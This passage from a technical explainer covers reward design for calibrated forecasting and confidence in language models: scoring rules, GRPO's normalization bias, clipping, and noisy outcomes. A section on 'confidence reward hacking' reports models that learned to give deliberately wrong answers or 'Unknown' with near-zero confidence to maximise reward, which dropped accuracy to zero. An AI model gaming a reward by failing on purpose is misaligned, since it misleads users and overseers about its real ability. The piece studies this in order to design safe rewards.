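For every scoring rule, correcting bias accounted for the largest share of the improvement or tied for the largest. The rest came mostly from better information in the Brier-trained model and mostly from steadier forecasts in the log-trained model. These are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts, and their totals differ from the observed improvements by one or two percentage points.

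The distinction matters to someone who can ask for several forecasts, because combining them removes some of the noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, the Brier score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained model. With the median, the Brier-trained model also had the better log score, −0.503 against −0.505. The steadier model may be better for someone who acts on a single forecast.

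### How much one training run can show

Each row in the main comparison comes from one training run. Training is partly random, for example in which forecasts the model samples, so a second run with the same rule would give a somewhat different model. Turtel and colleagues therefore ran the log and Brier conditions three times each.

| Measure | Log, three runs | Log, mean | Brier, three runs | Brier, mean |
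|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.510, −0.510, −0.518 | −0.513 | −0.526, −0.527, −0.520 | −0.524 |
| Brier | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Calibration error | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |
| AUC | 0.743, 0.740, 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.733, 0.733, 0.752 | 0.740 |

On average, the log-trained models now had the better Brier score, reversing the order in the main comparison. The Brier-trained model's lead in ranking also disappeared. The log-trained models kept their lead on the log score, where their worst run beat the best Brier-trained run. If the training rule made no difference, all three log-trained runs would beat all three Brier-trained runs one time in 20.

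The difference in bias, information and noise also remained. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained models gained 2.5 points from information but lost 2.3 from noise and 1.2 from bias. The information gain and noise loss nearly cancel, which may be why the two groups ranked events equally well.

The spherical and beta rules had no such check. The Brier score varied by 0.0047 across the three Brier runs, more than the spread between the log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) models in the main comparison, so it would be unwise to rank those four. Only Beta(8,8) falls outside the range of the repeated runs.

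The runs also used different amounts of computation despite having the same number of updates, because the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as many tokens per answer as the spherical model. Extra length did not obviously help, since the model with the longest answers was the weakest of the five. All the runs shared one learning rate, which may have suited some rules better than others, and each rule might do better with its own settings.

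### Forecasts close to 0 and 1

Models sometimes forecast a probability of 0, and an unmodified log score would be minus infinity if the event happened. *Future-as-Label* and the five-rule experiment both treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, so the worst possible log score is ln 0.001, or −6.91. The five-rule experiment gave −8 to any answer without a readable probability, so a model could never score better by writing nonsense than by giving a bad forecast.

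Clipping leaves the log score unchanged between the two limits. Beyond them, it gives the model no reason to make finer distinctions, as with the limits of 1% and 99% described earlier. It also lowers the regret for a forecast of 0. If an event has a 1% chance, that regret drops from infinity to 0.014, the same as for a forecast of 0.1%. If the chance is 5%, it drops to 0.148.

Reinforcement learning compares the model's forecasts for the same question. If all eight forecasts are below 0.1%, they receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question even when the event happens.

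The software clips the forecast rather than the reward. If it instead left the forecast alone and set a minimum reward of −6.91, a model that lowered its forecast from 0.1% to 0 would lose nothing if the event happened and would gain slightly if it didn't. For any event with a chance below about 0.27%, the best report would be 0. Clipping the forecast avoids this because it limits the gain as well as the loss.

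Developers can also address the problem in the prompt. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes forecasting agents, includes an instruction never to assign an event a probability of 0 or 1 unless it is impossible or certain, because the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most heavily.

### Why the rule affects training

The same report is best under every strictly proper scoring rule, but a model learns to give it only with enough data and enough freedom to adjust its forecasts. After 200 updates on a few thousand questions, the result also depends on how large and how noisy each rule's gradients are on each kind of question.

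In this example, a model chooses between two forecasts on each of two questions. On the first, the true chance is 10% and the options are 10% and 0.1%. On the second, the true chance is 60% and the options are 60% and 40%. The table shows how much better the honest forecast scores on average, and how much this lead varies from one outcome to another.

| Question | Log: average lead | Log: standard deviation | Brier: average lead | Brier: standard deviation |
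|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 0.1% | 0.367 | 1.41 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.081 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.20 |

With the log score, the first question has more than four times the average lead of the second and about three and a half times the variation. With the Brier score, the first has a quarter of the second's average lead and less than a third of its variation. A model with limited training therefore learns more about unlikely events from the log score, and more about close calls from the Brier score. These differences come from the curvature w(t) described earlier, which for the log score is much greater near 0 and 1, and for the Brier score is constant.

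Curvature might also explain why the log-trained models were less noisy, though nobody has tested this. If a model's forecasts vary randomly around p with a small variance v, the variation lowers its expected score by about w(p) × v/2. Under the log score, the same variance lowers the expected score 2.8 times as much at 10% as at 50%, whereas under the Brier score the reduction is the same at every probability. Since most events in the data were unlikely, the log score penalised random variation most heavily where many of the forecasts were.

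The larger variation is a drawback because a few surprises can dominate a batch. On the first question, the 10% forecast usually scores 0.10 lower than the 0.1% forecast, but one time in ten it scores 4.61 higher. Consistent with this, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post from Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, reported that the Brier score gave more stable training than the log score. It suggested that bounded rewards produce less variable gradients. The post doesn't include results for the log runs, so the size of the difference is unclear. The log runs in the five-rule experiment went well, perhaps partly because clipping limited the effect of the largest surprises.

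Mantic also trained gpt-oss-120b, on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Search agents first collect and summarise information. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, each with a weight and a distribution over dates, and software uses these to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline. On questions from a Metaculus tournament, training on the Brier score raised the average Baseline score, which is a rescaled log score, from 38.6 to 45.8. That was slightly above the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Predicting 18.8% for every question, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without the research and the tools for describing scenarios, training added about three points instead of seven.

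### How an algorithm can undo a proper rule

A proper rule guarantees that honesty has the highest expected reward. Some training algorithms rescale the reward before they use it, and the guarantee may not survive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used algorithms for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each:

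advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful, while subtracting the mean is not.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group consists of two forecasts, 70% and 99%. Under the log score, the 99% forecast scores 0.35 higher than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 3.40 lower if it doesn't, for an average of 0.78 lower. But with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the better one's advantage into +1 and the other's into −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 99% forecast therefore gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. This gives the predictor a reason to exaggerate, as contestants for a single prize do when only winning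 counts.

The same problem is milder in larger groups. The next table shows average advantages for a group of four forecasts when the true chance is again 70%.

| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average, without division | Average, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.212 | 0.592 | 0.029 | −0.640 |
| 70% | −0.058 | 0.304 | 0.051 | −0.092 |
| 80% | 0.076 | −0.101 | 0.023 | 0.293 |
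| 90% | 0.194 | −0.795 | −0.103 | 0.439 |

The first two columns of advantages are the rewards minus the group mean, before any division, and the honest forecast has the highest average. After division, the 90% forecast has the highest average and the honest forecast's average is negative, so the update makes the honest forecast less likely.

The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.151 if the event happens and 0.521 if it doesn't, since the log score changes faster when a confident forecast is wrong. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast is then approximately

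p × (reward if yes − mean if yes)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (reward if no − mean if no)/σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the two standard deviations. Dividing by a smaller number for yes than for no has the same effect as raising the event's probability. In this group, the update favours the forecast that would be best if the chance were about 89%.

The bias then grows, because as the forecasts move up, σ₀ increases relative to σ₁, which raises the apparent probability further. When all the forecasts in a group lie close together, each one's divided advantage after a yes is the exact opposite of its advantage after a no. The forecasts then keep drifting towards 0 or 1, whichever matches the more likely outcome.

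The division produces the same drift under every smooth proper rule, not just the log score, at least when the forecasts are close together. A small increase in the forecast q raises the score after a yes by (1 − q)w(q) times the increase, and lowers it after a no by q × w(q) times the increase, so the ratio of gain to loss is 1 − q to q whatever the weight w. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they calculated advantages for the Brier score, and suspected that it occurs with strictly proper rules in general.

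They first tested the log score on artificial data, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories and a different true probability for each category. With GRPO, the model forecast 1%, the lowest value available, in every category with a true probability below 50%, and 99%, the highest, in every category above 50%. They compared GRPO with three alternatives that lack its division step: GRPO with the division removed; Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward; and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average of the other rewards in the group. With all three, the model's forecasts matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

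They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes. The model gave the probability that a change to one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in the cell.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: calibration error | Artificial data: accuracy | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
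|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

A forecast counts as accurate here if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The four algorithms were almost equally accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

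Turtel and Franklin's team found the same effect in forecasts of real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model's output described an event as extremely unlikely and then gave the forecast "0.000". Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

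Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break off mid-word, so the researchers added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. These penalties don't depend on the forecast, so they don't change which forecast is best to report. With the penalties and 100,000 additional generated questions, the model reached a Brier score of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.202 and 0.093, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 and 0.043.

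The five-rule experiment and Mantic's training both left out the division. The five-rule experiment also left out the common penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty would have made the model trade accuracy against similarity to its original forecasts, so honesty would no longer have been the only aim of training.

### One outcome for each event

Even an unbiased update is very noisy when each question has a single outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and compare forecasts of 60% and 70% under the Brier score. The honest 60% forecast scores better by 0.13 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.07 if it does. Its expected advantage is only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.098, so it takes about 380 independent questions for that advantage to be twice the standard error of the observed average.

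Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure the harm from training on random outcomes. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model in three ways. He rewarded one version for getting close to the right answer. For another, he treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random outcome, so a problem whose answer was 60 had a 60% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0. He rewarded a third only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first version gave the right answer about 75% of the time, the format-only version about 67.5% and the random-outcome version about 65%, so training on random outcomes seemed worse than training on format alone. In another experiment, models trained on real outcomes ended up predicting 50% for every question.

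Levy used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and later added a note that this weakens his results on outcomes. It also makes the comparison unfair, because the division distorts the incentive only when the outcome is random. When the reward measures distance from a known number, the best answer in a group stays the best after division. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from noise and how much came from the algorithm.

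A post on the forum LessWrong, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, defends training on outcomes by comparing it to pretraining. A language model predicting the next token sometimes gets a low score for an excellent forecast because the writer made a typo, but this noise averages out as the learning rate falls. The improvements in *Future-as-Label* and the five-rule experiment support this view. However, pretraining uses far more examples, and noise averages out much more slowly when the outcomes are related.

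American football illustrates the second difficulty. A model might forecast after every play whether the team with the ball will win, but all the plays in a game share one final result, so a hundred plays from one game are far less informative than a hundred from separate games. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) describes such data as noisy and highly correlated, and uses simulations to show how hard it is to fit an accurate model to them.

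Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that training on the results of National Football League games made forecasts of those games less calibrated. They replaced each result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. If this share equals the true chance of winning, r, the best forecast stays the same, because the Brier reward for a forecast q, −(q − r)², differs from the average reward over random outcomes only by a constant that doesn't depend on q. In the earlier comparison, the 60% forecast would now score 0.01 higher than the 70% one every time. Levy had similarly trained on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes, with better results.

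Both substitutes limit what the model can learn. If the past win rate doesn't account for a quarterback's injury, a model that correctly lowers its forecast will lose reward. A model trained on market prices can at best learn to agree with the market. Singh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market, but the market was slightly more accurate, which they attribute to live game information that their model did not have.

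They also found that rewarding the final probability damaged the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning trains the model on every token that came before a good score, and with noisy scores this gradually made the reasoning incoherent. They avoided this either by having the model forecast without reasoning, which is how it matched the market, or by training it only on the tokens of the forecast. The second method preserved reasoning that supported the forecast, but training could no longer improve that reasoning.

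## When the predictor chooses an answer and states its confidence

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot make it rain, the model can affect the outcome it forecasts. It can make the forecast easier by finding a better answer or by giving one that is certain to be wrong.

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, and the reward is the log score of its stated confidence c, which is ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. With p = 0.7 and an honest confidence of 70%, the model's expected score is −0.611. If the question is about a Roman emperor and the model answers "banana" with a confidence just above zero, it scores almost zero, the highest score possible. Under the negative Brier score, the best answer with 70% confidence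 averages −0.21, and "banana" again scores almost zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Both rules are still strictly proper, since honest confidence scores best whichever answer the model gives. But strict propriety doesn't determine which answer the model should give. An honest predictor's expected score is a convex function of p, the probability that its answer is correct, and under these rules it is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model that doesn't know the right answer can therefore get the highest expected score by giving an answer it is certain is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

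### One point for a correct answer

The obvious remedy is to add a point when the answer is correct. Under the Brier version, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is never below zero, and it rises with p, so the model should always give its best answer. Under the log version, honest confidence earns

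p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The table shows the expected reward for a model's best answer with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Log | Log plus 1 | Negative Brier | Negative Brier plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 40% | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 60% | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
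| 80% | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.64 |

With the log score plus 1 for a correct answer, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than the model's best answer until p reaches about 0.65. Small improvements in accuracy can also lower the expected reward, which rises with accuracy only when p is above 0.27. If more work on a difficult question raises the model's chance of being right from 20% to 25%, its expected reward falls from −0.300 to −0.312. The model could recover the difference by giving its best answer 80% of the time, writing gibberish otherwise, and honestly reporting 20% confidence.

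### The condition for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that such a reward favours both honest confidence and the best available answer exactly when it meets these conditions:

- There is a function h for which f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c), where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
- h(c) is never positive.
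- As c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as high as g(c).

The first two conditions make the reward proper, and −h is the weight w from the earlier section on yes-or-no questions. The third ensures that becoming more accurate never lowers the expected reward. The honest expected reward is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), and its slope is f(p) − g(p) because the first condition makes the terms with f′ and g′ cancel. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, the slope is never negative. If h is also negative everywhere, an honest confidence earns strictly more than any other, and greater accuracy strictly raises the expected reward. The accuracy reward has h = 0. It gives no reason to choose a wrong answer deliberately, but it also gives no reason to state an honest confidence.

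The third condition also determines the minimum bonus for correctness. It is 1 point for the Brier and spherical scores and 1.57 for the beta rule with a = b = ½. No finite bonus is enough for the log score, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proved this for fixed bonuses in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

An unlimited penalty is safe if it applies only to confident errors. Tan and colleagues tested a hybrid reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. The third condition still holds because right and wrong answers both score zero at zero confidence. The ordinary log score fails because its penalty for a right answer also grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

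### Accuracy after training

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on four sets of questions to see whether models would learn to give wrong answers on purpose. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several supplied texts, and HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the texts at random. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. The training algorithm left out the division by the standard deviation, which can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

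| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Log only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log plus 1 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Twice negative Brier, plus 1 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Log divided by 5.3, plus 1 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
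| Negative Brier plus 1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

Without a bonus for correctness, both proper rules reduced accuracy to almost zero. With the log score plus 1, the model's accuracy fell by about two thirds on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and nine tenths on hard ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the model stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

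Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the bonus at 1 also violates the third condition. The expected reward for honest reporting becomes p(2p − 1), so a deliberately wrong answer earns more when p is below 50%. That threshold is lower than the log version's 65%, and the model lost less accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified than it did with the log version. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed under both rewards.

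A model in training may not discover the behaviour that earns the most reward in theory. On hard BigMath problems, accuracy under the log score plus 1 fell only from 32.3% to 27.5%, even though the average chance of success was far below 65%. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% to 64.7%. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when a model learns to answer wrongly on purpose.

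A safe reward does not guarantee good training either. The hybrid meets all three conditions, yet the model trained on it was right on only 33.1% of easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on accuracy alone. This is possibly because the hybrid gives very little reward for improving on hard questions. When p is small, a predictor that reports its confidence honestly expects a reward of about p²/2, half of what it would expect under the Brier score plus 1.

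The choice among safe rewards also affects whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. If the true chance is 70%, saying 90% instead lowers the expected reward by 0.130 under the hybrid, and saying 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier version, both mistakes lower it by 0.04. A model that is unsure of its own accuracy therefore does better under the hybrid if it errs towards lower confidence. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence. The trained models were generally less confident when the penalty was heavier, and those trained on accuracy alone were the most overconfident.

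### Limiting the log score

Developers can make the log score safe by clipping the stated confidence to between ε and 1 − ε, as they do with forecasts of events. At the lower limit, a right answer earns ln ε and a wrong one ln(1 − ε), so the bonus for correctness must be at least

ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

This is 4.6 points for a limit of 1% and 6.9 points for 0.1%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the best report under a clipped log reward is the true probability, or the nearest limit if that probability is outside the range.

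Tan and colleagues achieved the same effect by shrinking the penalty. Their models could state 101 levels of confidence, the lowest being 1/202, or about 0.5%. They kept the bonus at 1 and divided the log score by ln 202, or about 5.3, which is equivalent to leaving the log score alone and raising the bonus to 5.3. With this reward, accuracy stayed close to that of the accuracy-only model. Tan and colleagues trace the idea of a truncated log score to Shuford and colleagues, whose 1966 work also considered a forecaster who names possible answers and earns a bonus if the right one is among them.

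The larger bonus makes calibration matter less relative to accuracy. For each point that a correct answer earns, stating 60% confidence when the true probability is 40% lowers the expected score by 0.015 under the shrunken log score and 0.040 under the Brier score. But the log score penalizes extreme overconfidence more, with a reduction of 0.081 for stating 99% when the true probability is 80%, compared with 0.036 under the Brier score.

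### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both, so the model often had to guess. They trained separate models on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares RLCR with the accuracy reward, using the same measure of calibration error as before. The "other tasks" columns show the HotpotQA-trained models' average results on six sets of questions unlike their training data.

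| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Accuracy reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
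| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The classifier in the third row is a second language model that Damani and colleagues trained with the log score to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The log score is safe here because the classifier can't change those answers. RLCR was calibrated about as well or better, and it uses only one model. On maths, though, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

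Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than rewarding calibration did. On HotpotQA, the accuracy-trained model's calibration error was 0.37 without the analysis and 0.34 with it. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its output was less than half as long.

The RLCR model's error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also asked the same question repeatedly and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to that on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions, because the reward scores one answer at a time and does not compare the model's confidence across attempts. Weighting each attempt's vote by its stated confidence still gave more accurate answers than a simple majority vote.

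A later comparison showed a larger drop in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems and averaged their results over six tests. Compared with the accuracy reward, RLCR reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22, but also reduced its accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. Under the theorem, calibration and accuracy do not conflict at the optimum, but a model with limited training may have to give up some of one to improve the other.

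Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the method penalises the squared difference between this confidence and the confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it penalises the square of the confidence in the reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% for Llama, and calibration error fell further, to 0.18 and 0.25.

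The extra penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper, however. If both have a strength of 1, the model does best by stating a confidence of

p / [1 + p(1 − p)],

which is 48% when the true chance is 60%. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from a built-in understatement that offsets the models' usual overconfidence.

### "Unknown" as a forecast

The same reward works for forecasts without a fixed list of outcomes, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate roughly 52,000 such questions from news articles. Their forecaster names one outcome and states the probability that it is right, and another language model checks whether that outcome matches what happened.

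They began with the RLCR reward, which they call the Brier score. The trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples. In theory, making a guess and honestly stating its probability p of being right is always at least as good, since this earns p² on average. But if p is 5%, the average is only 0.0025, and even a correct guess earns just 0.0975, so the model has little incentive to look for unlikely answers.

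Chandak and colleagues added a second point for correctness. The expected reward for stating confidence honestly becomes p + p², or 0.0525 for the 5% guess, about 21 times as much as before. The best confidence to state is unchanged, because the extra point does not depend on it. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of samples. On 207 validation questions, accuracy improved and the Brier score stayed about the same. Training on accuracy alone gave a negative Brier score, counting only the first correctness point, which is worse than the zero a forecaster would get by stating 0% confidence in every answer.

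The final model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion parameters. It trained on the generated questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, for which the reward was the Brier score without the extra point. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, though some of the larger models tested were more accurate. Its calibration also improved on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

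### Whether accuracy grading encourages guessing

The forecasters' "Unknown" was a problem because the researchers wanted guesses. In other settings, people often complain that language models guess too much. As Tan and colleagues recount, Kalai and co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that grading models on accuracy alone encourages hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. An answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model gets the best expected grade by never answering "I don't know".

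One proposed quiz penalises errors. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a chance p of being right should answer only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

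A single threshold reveals only which side of it the model's confidence falls on. Other researchers therefore average the quiz over many thresholds. The model states a confidence c, and the software treats it as having answered every quiz with a threshold below c and abstained from the rest. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the reward is

∫ w(t) dt for a right answer, and −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one,

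with both integrals running from 0 to c. Giving every threshold the same weight produces the hybrid reward, and a weight of 2(1 − t) produces RLCR's reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this form is safe, and that every safe reward has this form apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Penalising wrong guesses and rewarding honest confidence therefore lead to the same family of rewards.

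A model that states its confidence may not need to abstain, since it can give its best guess and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer whose confidence is below 10% with "I do not know". This keeps unlikely guesses available to a forecaster who wants them, but it works only if the confidence is well calibrated and the user pays attention to it. Tan and colleagues point out that when the information needed for an answer is missing, it is unclear whether a model should speculate with near-zero confidence or say "not enough information" with 100% confidence.

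Where false claims would do more harm than silence, a developer may want the model to give up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues show how to shift a safe reward so that extra accuracy raises the expected reward only above a chosen probability of being right. But the probability at which the model should start answering can be higher. If a developer shifts RLCR's reward so that extra accuracy starts to raise it at 25%, a deliberately wrong answer or an "Unknown" still earns more on average than an honest attempt until the chance of being right reaches 50%.

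The evidence that accuracy rewards make models overconfident is mixed. Damani and colleagues found that training on accuracy raised calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. Lee and Lee found an increase from 0.34 to 0.48 on unfamiliar tasks for Qwen3-8B, but almost no change for Qwen2.5-7B. As shown earlier, the accuracy reward directly rewards putting all the probability on one answer. It ignores stated confidence, so these changes in calibration error are side effects of training.

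### Correctness minus probability

When a model chooses from a list, the probability it gives its chosen answer can serve as its confidence, so it does not need to write one down. Rewarding only correctness would distort that probability, as *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also notes. The reward used for SanSi, described earlier, avoids this by subtracting the answer's own probability. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *Narrow Decision Models*.

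Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let y(a) be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. The model samples an answer and receives y(a) − q(a). As with the reward for chains of thought, the average update is

Σ q(a) × [y(a) − q(a)] × ∇ln q(a).

Since q(a) × ∇ln q(a) equals ∇q(a), this is

Σ [y(a) − q(a)] × ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [q(a) − y(a)]².

The sum on the right is the Brier score, so the average update is half the gradient of the negative Brier score. The factor of one half changes only the step size. *SanSi* shows that if the software also subtracts the average reward of a group of G sampled answers, the gradient is further multiplied by (G − 1)/G.

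Take the question whose answers A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average reward is −0.3 for choosing A, +0.2 for B and +0.1 for C, so training moves probability away from A. If the model reports the true probabilities, all three average rewards are zero, so on average the update doesn't change the probabilities.

The derivation holds only if the software treats the reward as a fixed number during each update. If the software also computed how the weights affect the subtracted probability, the best report would be 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267, which is too close to uniform. The average reward is a poor measure of progress because an honest report and a uniform one both average zero.

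With this reward, a model can't combine a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence, as it could when it wrote the confidence separately. If it always chose the same wrong option, it would be giving that option a probability of 1 and would lose a full point every time.

Antunes and colleagues trained their models directly on proper scoring rules because they knew the right answers and sampling would only have added noise. The sampled reward is useful when we can observe only the outcome of one choice. In their example, a legal office sends a court notice to one of its units and learns whether that unit was correct. If it wasn't, the office still doesn't know which unit should have received the notice, so it has no reference answer for a log score.

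## Forecasts that change what they predict

The proof that a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome. McCarthy listed this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). It holds for a forecast of rain but fails for a forecast that a bank will collapse, because customers who read the forecast may withdraw their money.

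A performative prediction is a forecast that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world by being made. Sometimes the change is the forecast's whole purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it.

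### A worked example

Suppose that announcing a probability r for an event makes its actual probability 0.2 + 0.7r. The table shows a predictor's expected score for different values of r.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected log score | Expected negative Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | −0.637 | −0.222 |
| 80% | 76% | −0.556 | −0.184 |
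| 95% | 86.5% | −0.449 | −0.124 |
| 99% | 89.3% | −0.502 | −0.105 |
| 100% | 90% | minus infinity | −0.100 |

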